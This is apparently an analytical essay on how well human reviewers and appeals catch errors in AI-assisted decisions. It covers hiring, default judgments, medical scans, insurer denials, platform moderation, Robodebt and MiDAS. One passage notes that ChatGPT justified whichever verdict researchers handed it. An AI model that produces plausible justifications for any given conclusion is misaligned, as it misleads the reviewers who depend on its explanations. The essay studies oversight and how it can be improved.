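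The formula suggests that higher stakes should help reviewers catch more errors, but only if they raise *G*, which measures what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. An applicant's lost salary affects *G* only to the extent that the recruiter cares about the applicant or the employer holds the recruiter responsible for mistakes. A decision can therefore become much more serious for the person affected without giving the reviewer any more reason to check it.

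The model assumes that the reviewer knows how reliable both she and the software are. A reviewer who overrates the software will still defer to it too much when the stakes are high. That may be why the high-stakes group deferred more with the block creatures, when the model would have predicted less deference.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether paying people differently could fix the problem. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI suggestion and a confidence level for each. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p for any answer they worked out themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus for any answer they worked out themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

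The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on the photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, while the flat bonus lowered it to 48.2%. Many people in the flat-bonus group said they would work out the answer and then submitted the AI's suggestion, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% in the group with no bonus. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also admitted doing this for the money.

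Even the targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. People also worked more slowly, finishing about 24 photographs instead of 25, so on average they probably got slightly fewer right in total, which would matter in an office with a queue.

An employer would struggle to copy the scheme for CV screening. The bonus depends on knowing whether the independent answer was right, and an employer cannot know that for rejected applicants. Paying recruiters simply for disagreeing with the software would encourage the same kind of gaming as the flat bonus.

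### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Studies of hiring give more evidence about the setting in which review happens, although none of them varied the stakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for up to four jobs each. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

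Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. They favoured White candidates for a well-paid job 90% of the time when simulated AI advice recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the advice had a milder bias, modelled on the behaviour of real language models, participants' choices were skewed by almost exactly as much as the recommendations. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still followed it, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

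When people took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task, their choices shifted by about 13% against stereotypes. Comparisons of individual conditions were not statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

These participants were not professional recruiters, and they had nothing to lose by choosing badly. In 15% of the original trials they picked the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded those trials. The design also made the bias nearly impossible to catch in a single vacancy, because the four main candidates were equally good and either pair was a defensible choice. A person would have had to compare many vacancies to see that the software consistently favoured one race.

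Professionals resisted the software more, but this did not remove the bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

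About a third of the professionals got no AI advice, another third got advice from software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from software that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind of software they had. The professionals followed both kinds about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the software gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money.

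The advice still changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The discriminatory software turned this into a preference for men, while the fair software removed the gender preference but did not reduce bias by nationality.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not suggest that reviewers simply follow the algorithm. They can ignore good advice as well as absorb bad advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms, and found that they overrode fair advice partly to suit their own preferences.

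In follow-up interviews with 13 professionals, participants said they were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions than for important ones. This is some evidence that the stakes matter to professionals, but it relies on self-reports from a few people. Participants also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

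Data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, are more encouraging. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. The search results hide names, photographs and gender. Software also offers a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiter can examine the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compared women's chance of being contacted with men's as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances.

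If Jobindex had contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.813, and those who examined it and then searched for more candidates reached 0.854. The second group's later searches were more balanced, at 0.876, than their selections from the list, at 0.791. The ratio also rose as these recruiters looked more closely, from 0.734 among the candidates whose entries they saw to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened.

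Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect the vacancies as much as the software. The ratio also uses all the CVs available online, whether or not they suited the job, so it measures balance, and a balanced list can still leave out the best candidate. Kaya works for Jobindex.

The Danish recruiters improved on biased recommendations, while the American participants mostly reproduced them. The recruiters were professionals who contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could search for candidates the software had missed. The Americans had only five CVs, which displayed each candidate's race, and a four-minute limit.

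### Reviewers who can check the source

Some court decisions matter a great deal to one side but get very little attention. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, an uncontested ruling that may lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

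Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects serious enough to block them. It spent no more than a few minutes on each case, even though the debtors' wages were at risk.

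The team built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and links its answer to the relevant passage or table in the court papers. The team then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a 6% improvement, and 26% faster. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on whether the creditor had properly shown the balance owed. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students would have spotted.

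The unaided students' results are also a rough test of whether people notice more serious errors more readily. These students caught 86% of the defects that a creditor could fix by amending the papers, but 73% of those that should have blocked the judgment. Only 11 of the 204 unaided reviews involved a blocking defect, and some kinds of defect are harder to find than others, but there is no sign in these figures that seriousness made an error easier to catch. With the assistant, students caught nine of the 11 blocking defects instead of eight. They improved much more on inflated claims, catching 17 of 18 instead of 11 of 18.

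The students worked under better conditions than the court's attorneys, with an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes a case. The attorneys have more experience, which might help them spot mistakes the students missed or might make them quicker to approve cases without careful checking.

The result is also better than one would expect from earlier research. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people alone beat the software and to worsen them where the software beat people. In the court study, the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, yet students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of them. The margins were one to three percentage points,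 and the researchers did not show them to be statistically significant.

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI help and once without, two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without help and 96.4% with it, compared with about 91% for the software alone. Clinicians without training in sports medicine gained most, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%.

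Across 8,000 readings, the software corrected 833 mistakes but also introduced 132, nearly half of the 290 that remained. When the software was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly without it, the clinician followed it about a quarter of the time. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the software had misled them, so asking staff is not a reliable way for a hospital to find out how much they over-rely on software.

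Explaining the software's reasoning offers limited protection. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when the AI also explained its predictions. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound reasonable. In the hotel-review experiment, ChatGPT justified whichever verdict the researchers gave it. The court assistant's links, by contrast, let a student who doubts a date open the page and read it.

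### Approval prompts in consumer software

People who use AI agents may review more requests in a day than a court attorney does. A coding agent can prompt the user for approval before each command it runs or file it changes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts.

Much of that approval may be real agreement. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a user who read every request and caught every danger would still approve 99%. But few people would read that carefully for long. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, the user has to read for about five and a half hours to find one. On most days, most people could approve every request without reading it and no harm would result.

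In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings that a site's security certificate was faulty, but only 23% of warnings about malicious software, perhaps because people take more care when a warning sounds more serious. Firefox users clicked through only 33% of certificate warnings, although the threat was the same, so how often a warning appears and how much work it takes to dismiss probably matter as well.

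An agent's developer can apply this by having the agent ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, four of which could do damage that the user cannot undo. Approving all 200 at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes. The user could instead spend four minutes on each of the four dangerous requests and finish slightly sooner. The developer would have to let the agent take the other 196 actions without approval, in a setting where the user can reverse them. The software would also have to recognise the four dangerous requests, because the user would never see any that it missed.

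### Conditions that helped reviewers

Giving reviewers access to the primary evidence is the best-supported way to help them catch errors. It helped law students most when they had to search many pages for a particular fact, because checking a cited passage is quicker than finding it. An automated CV screener could link each part of a score to the CV lines it is based on, though this would help a recruiter catch misreadings more than judge who would be good at the job.

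Extra time helps when reviewers have something to check. The law students had up to ten minutes a case, while the researchers' trained annotators, who determined the correct answers, took 14 minutes. Giving all 30,000 Los Angeles requests ten minutes instead of four would take 3,000 more hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time attorneys. That seems worthwhile if it catches even some of the judgments that the court should not have granted. But extra time did little for participants who were guessing about fake reviews or unfamiliar bones.

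Sending reviewers fewer cases is the cheapest way to give them more time for each, but it works only if the software picks the right cases. The targeted bonus for classifying photographs also depended on good selection, because it directed effort to the images where the AI's confidence was lowest.

The evidence is weaker for the popular recommendation that reviewers judge a case before seeing the software's answer. Haduong and Smith cite an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to anchor on advice that appeared after a delay. But participants in their own study and in Johnson's always judged first, and both groups still abandoned right answers to follow wrong advice. At Jobindex, the recruiters who looked at the software's list first made the more balanced selections. Recording an independent first judgement is still useful, because it shows an organisation how often the software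 leads reviewers to change a right answer to a wrong one. The clinicians' denials suggest that an organisation can't find this out any other way.

A hospital could also hide the software's answer when it is most likely to mislead. In the knee study, the software misled clinicians more often than it corrected them when its output fell within a certain range of uncertainty. Withholding those answers would cut misled readings by an estimated 42%. That estimate comes from a simulation using the clinicians' earlier unaided answers, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would behave if some answers were missing. They might take a missing answer as a warning and look harder, or lose patience with the tool.

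Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they rarely find out at work, and EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Radiologists can compare their readings with what surgery later finds, but recruiters have no similar way to check their rejections.

In emergency triage, several of these conditions fail together when the department is full. Nurses have less time per patient and more interruptions, so the referral rule should use their error rate on a busy night. If crowding doubles a nurse's error rate from 3% to 6%, the threshold in the earlier triage example rises from 4% to 7%, before counting the longer wait that each referral now causes. The software should then send her fewer patients, and the hospital should make sure she has enough time for each one.

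## Whether appeals correct the errors that matter

When every reviewer has missed a mistake, the person it harms can still appeal. For the appeal to work, that person must learn of the decision, see a ground for challenging it, file in time, reach a reviewer who looks at the case afresh, and get a remedy that still helps. If four in five of the wrongly treated people who reached each step got through it, only about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The organisation's appeal records would not show the problem, because they cover only the people who filed.

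### How to read an overturn rate

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 adverse decisions, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Five hundred people appeal, including 400 whose decisions were wrong. Reviewers reverse 360 of those 400 decisions and reject the other 140 appeals. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is 360 out of 500, or 72%. But the organisation has corrected only 360 of its 1,000 wrong decisions, or 36%.

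The overturn rate can stay the same while the repair rate falls sharply. If the organisation made its appeal form so hard to find that only 50 people appealed, and 36 of them won, the overturn rate would still be 72%, but the repair rate would be 3.6%. A high overturn rate may mean that the original decisions were poor, that only people with strong cases appeal, or that reviewers give in easily. To calculate the repair rate, someone has to find out how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

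Even the repair rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 wrong decisions cost the person $10,000 each and the other 900 cost $100 each. Appeals undo 85% of the harm if 90 of the 360 successful ones concern the serious errors, but only 12% if ten do. The lower figure might arise because the worst-affected people are too ill to fill in a form.

### Medicare Advantage denials

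The largest set of appeal figures for high-stakes decisions comes from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures do not separate automated denials from manual ones.

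Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. About 9% of all denials, or some 380,000, were reversed at least partly, and the other 3.7 million stood.

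A reversal does not prove that the first decision was wrong, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. Insurers may also have their own reasons to reverse a denial. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse their denials before that stage.

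Newer figures fit this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but only 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic independent review. These figures cover only non-urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be real. Insurers also need to publish only percentages, so one that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

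An audit gives a better estimate of how many errors appeals miss. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), the US health department's inspector general took a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. The office estimated that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed about 3% of the denials, so they corrected at most 23% of the wrong ones. KFF's totals for all of 2019 imply that insurers reversed about 6% of denials, which would raise that maximum to nearly half. People now appeal more often, so appeals may correct more of the errors, but finding out would take a new audit.

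People do seem to appeal more when more is at stake. The inspector general's latest reports cover requests for care after a hospital stay, and KFF compares them with what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023:

| Type of care | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
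| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The price of a stay only roughly measures what a patient loses without it, but even for the most expensive care, nearly two-thirds of denials went unchallenged. The overturn rates are also a poor guide here, because appeals reversed a similar share of all denials in both systems even though the rates were 95% and 36%.

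HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) draws attention to the nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. If the unappealed denials were similar, most of them were wrong too. However, a larger share of them may have been correct, because people with weak cases are less likely to appeal.

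Winning an appeal also takes time. The first denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. *ICYMI* reports that 17% of appellants waited ten days or more, though its publisher, AHCA/NCAL, is a trade body for nursing homes, which gain when insurers approve more stays. Patients who win an appeal get into the facility, but they have already lost about a week of recovery.

### Platform complaints in the EU

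Online platforms in the EU must hear users' complaints, and users can take a dispute to an outside body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% on 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN.

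These figures are also overturn rates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that the EU's eight largest social platforms reported 630 million moderation decisions in the same six months, including 169 million by TikTok and 52 million by YouTube. Combined with the figures above, this means that complaints equalled about 9% of TikTok's decisions and reversals about 4%, while for YouTube the shares were about 14% and 1%. These percentages are rough because some complaints come from people whose reports of bad content the platform rejected, and because platforms often publish contradictory figures about the same activity, as the paper also found. They also don't measure how many of the unchallenged removals were wrong.

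Very few users take their complaints to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 outside disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but a loss does not always mean that someone examined the content and found the platform wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these outside bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it made more than 10,200 decisions in a year and found for the user in 88% of them. But 72% of its decisions were default wins for users, issued because the platform had not sent the disputed content. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Platforms sent enough material for it to review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over account suspensions, and it sided with the user in 35% of those it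 reviewed.

A default win may change nothing, because platforms don't have to follow the decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, another dispute body, where Eder and Russo work. Nearly 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with the body's recommendation, compared with about 13% of cases on Meta's platforms, where fewer than 7% of complainants got what they had asked for. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long time for somebody who earns a living from a suspended account.

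### Why appeals did not stop two failing systems

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-fraud software, stopped most appeals before they began. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so somebody who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed. In 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court, the agency stopped letting the software decide cases alone.

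Some people appealed and won under Australia's Robodebt scheme, yet it ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme also relied on averaging. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the ones when they earned nothing. The department then asked them to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

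In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. An appeal by the department would have led to a published ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. In November of that year, Deanna Amato's case forced the government to concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people.

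Each successful appeal ended one person's dispute and left the method in use. The department could lose every appeal and still collect from everybody who didn't file one. Better notice would have helped many people in Michigan, but Australia needed a rule requiring the department to stop collecting similar debts after a decision against its method, until it had appealed the decision or reopened those debts.

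### Identical CVs, different scores

Rejected job applicants face an earlier obstacle, because they may have no way to discover that anything went wrong. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, using their free trials. The researchers created ten identical vacancies and sent each one the same CV under a different test name. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports that Talenteria's scores for one legal officer's CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, so the same person could have passed or failed if the pass mark were 6.

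Manatal was more consistent on one CV, giving it 28% in eight of ten attempts, but it scored a ChatGPT-written CV at both 55% and 78%. Both platforms scored ChatGPT's CVs higher than the human-written ones, even when the qualifications section still contained placeholder text. When the researchers set a pass mark on Talenteria, it put two candidates with a score of 2.83 in the reject folder but not others with the same score.

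The test involved two products and a handful of CVs, and the trial versions may differ from what paying employers use. Talenteria said it had since updated its models and now lets recruiters override scores. Talenteria (2026) also fairly pointed out that qualified people sometimes weigh the same CV differently. But an employer can do more about inconsistent software than about inconsistent people, because having software read a CV again costs almost nothing. The employer could have every CV scored five times and refer anyone whose scores fall on both sides of the pass mark to a recruiter.

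An applicant would need those repeated scores to see the problem, but she applies once and gets one rejection. The ICO found that employers tend to use automated scoring before any human contact, so she may have no recruiter to ask. Even if she obtained her score of 5.5, it would look like a judgement on her experience, and her file would not show that the same CV had scored 7.23 elsewhere. Privacy International could not test the platforms from a candidate's side, but it found no information on either company's website about how to challenge a score.

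An appeal that only reruns the software would be useless here. If a CV passes on three attempts in ten, about 30% of such appeals will succeed whether or not the applicants are suitable.

### What replaces an appeal in triage

A formal appeal comes too late for an emergency patient, so the hospital itself has to find and correct ratings that are too low. The obvious way is to reassess everyone who is waiting.

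Reassessment takes a lot of staff time. If 30 people are waiting and each check takes two minutes, checking everyone hourly takes one nurse full time. A patient who starts to deteriorate at a random moment will then wait half an hour on average for the next check. Checking every half-hour cuts the average to 15 minutes but takes two nurses. A department that cannot spare two nurses could check most patients hourly and those with doubtful ratings more often.

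Patients and relatives may notice a change before the next round, so they also need a direct route to a clinician who can change the rating. In England, Martha's Rule, which hospitals began to introduce in 2024, lets inpatients and their families ask for an urgent review by a different clinical team. A waiting room could offer the same thing through a call button or a named nurse. But patients who are confused, alone or unable to speak the language may not use a call button, just as they may not appeal, so the regular rounds have to cover them.

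Hospitals can also look for past errors without waiting for complaints. A search for patients whom the software rated non-urgent but who needed intensive care within a day would turn up many of the worst mistakes, including those that harmed people who died or never complained. Some of those patients will have deteriorated unpredictably, so a clinician would have to read each file.

### Putting the burden on the deployer

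Because many wrongly treated people never appeal, the organisation could review every adverse outcome without waiting for an appeal. In the earlier example, reviewing 500 appeals at an illustrative $50 each costs $25,000 and repairs 360 decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 outcomes costs $500,000. If reviewers still catch 90% of the errors they see, they repair 900 decisions, and each of the extra 540 repairs costs about $880. Reviewing every outcome is therefore worthwhile where a wrong decision does the person more than about $880 worth of harm, as wrongly denying a rehabilitation stay would but wrongly deleting a comment would not.

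The 90% figure is optimistic because people who appeal point to what is wrong, whereas reviewers in an automatic review have to find it unaided among mostly correct decisions. The Los Angeles court attorneys examined every request for a default judgment and still missed serious defects. Automatic review also exposes correct decisions to reversal. If reviewers wrongly reversed 2% of the 9,000 correct decisions, they would create 180 new errors.

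A cheaper variant lets the affected person supply missing information before the decision takes effect. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more staff have had to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen applicants. *Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (Wilson, 2026) reports a proposal by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky to go further by having the software explain why someone seems unsuitable and letting the applicant answer before the rejection becomes final. This would help with factual mistakes, such as a missing licence, while the post was still open. It would do little for the applicant with the unlucky score of 5.5, because the explanation would not show that the score was unstable.

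Better explanations would help people see grounds for challenging a decision. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules, Kerry Thornhill contrasts two notices to a job applicant. One says that the employer considered "employment information". The other says that the employer's records show four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve. Only the second lets her check the record or dispute how the employer counted her experience. Thornhill also wants employers to separate what produced the software's score from their own reasons for acting on it, and to record what any human decision-maker considered. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons that EU platforms must send users the most developed existing record of this kind, but that statement was designed for content moderation.

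Specific reasons can still mislead. Both recruitment platforms in Privacy International's test generated a summary of each candidate's strengths and gaps, but the wording varied between identical candidates, and neither platform showed how it turned the summaries into a number.

Auditing a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed costs far less than reviewing them all. In the worked example, 600 of the 9,500 unappealed decisions are wrong. An auditor who checks 500 of them at random should find about 32 errors, which implies roughly 600 in total. From that estimate and the 360 errors it repaired, the organisation can put its repair rate at about 38%, close to the true 36%. At $50 a case, the audit costs $25,000, the same as hearing the appeals.

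An audit can also find the causes of errors. The inspector general's reviewers found that some insurers had applied criteria not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and that others had asked for documents when the file already contained enough evidence. Correcting such a rule helps later patients, but it helps earlier ones only if the insurer also has to find and reopen denials based on the same rule.

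An auditor cannot tell which rejected job applicants would have done the job well. But unstable scores are easy to detect without that knowledge, as Privacy International showed by submitting the same CV ten times. A vendor could run this test before each software update and tell employers the result.

### Delay and strategic appeals

Reviewing decisions before they take effect delays everybody and gives people with weak cases a reason to object. Someone due to lose a benefit of $300 a week gains $1,800 from a six-week appeal, even a hopeless one, if payments continue and never have to be repaid. Requiring repayment would remove that incentive but frighten off some people with good cases. In hiring, keeping a post open for one applicant's review harms whoever would otherwise have got it. An employer could reduce that harm by reserving one of ten interview slots for applicants who win a review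 within a week.

Platforms already impose suspensions for unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million in the second half of 2025, about 1.52 million of them at YouTube. YouTube may receive an unusual number of unfounded complaints, or it may be rejecting valid ones, since it decides for itself which are unfounded. Users won a smaller share of their complaints there than at any other large platform that published outcomes. An outsider would have to read a sample of the rejected complaints to tell whether users or the platform were more often at fault.

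Organisations can also be strategic about appeals. An insurer can concede an appeal to keep it from an independent reviewer, a government department can cancel a debt before a court rules on it, and a platform can withhold the disputed content and accept a loss by default. Fees and limits on appeals would deter some users but would not prevent these tactics. A random audit is harder to manipulate, provided the auditor chooses the cases and the organisation has to hand over the files.
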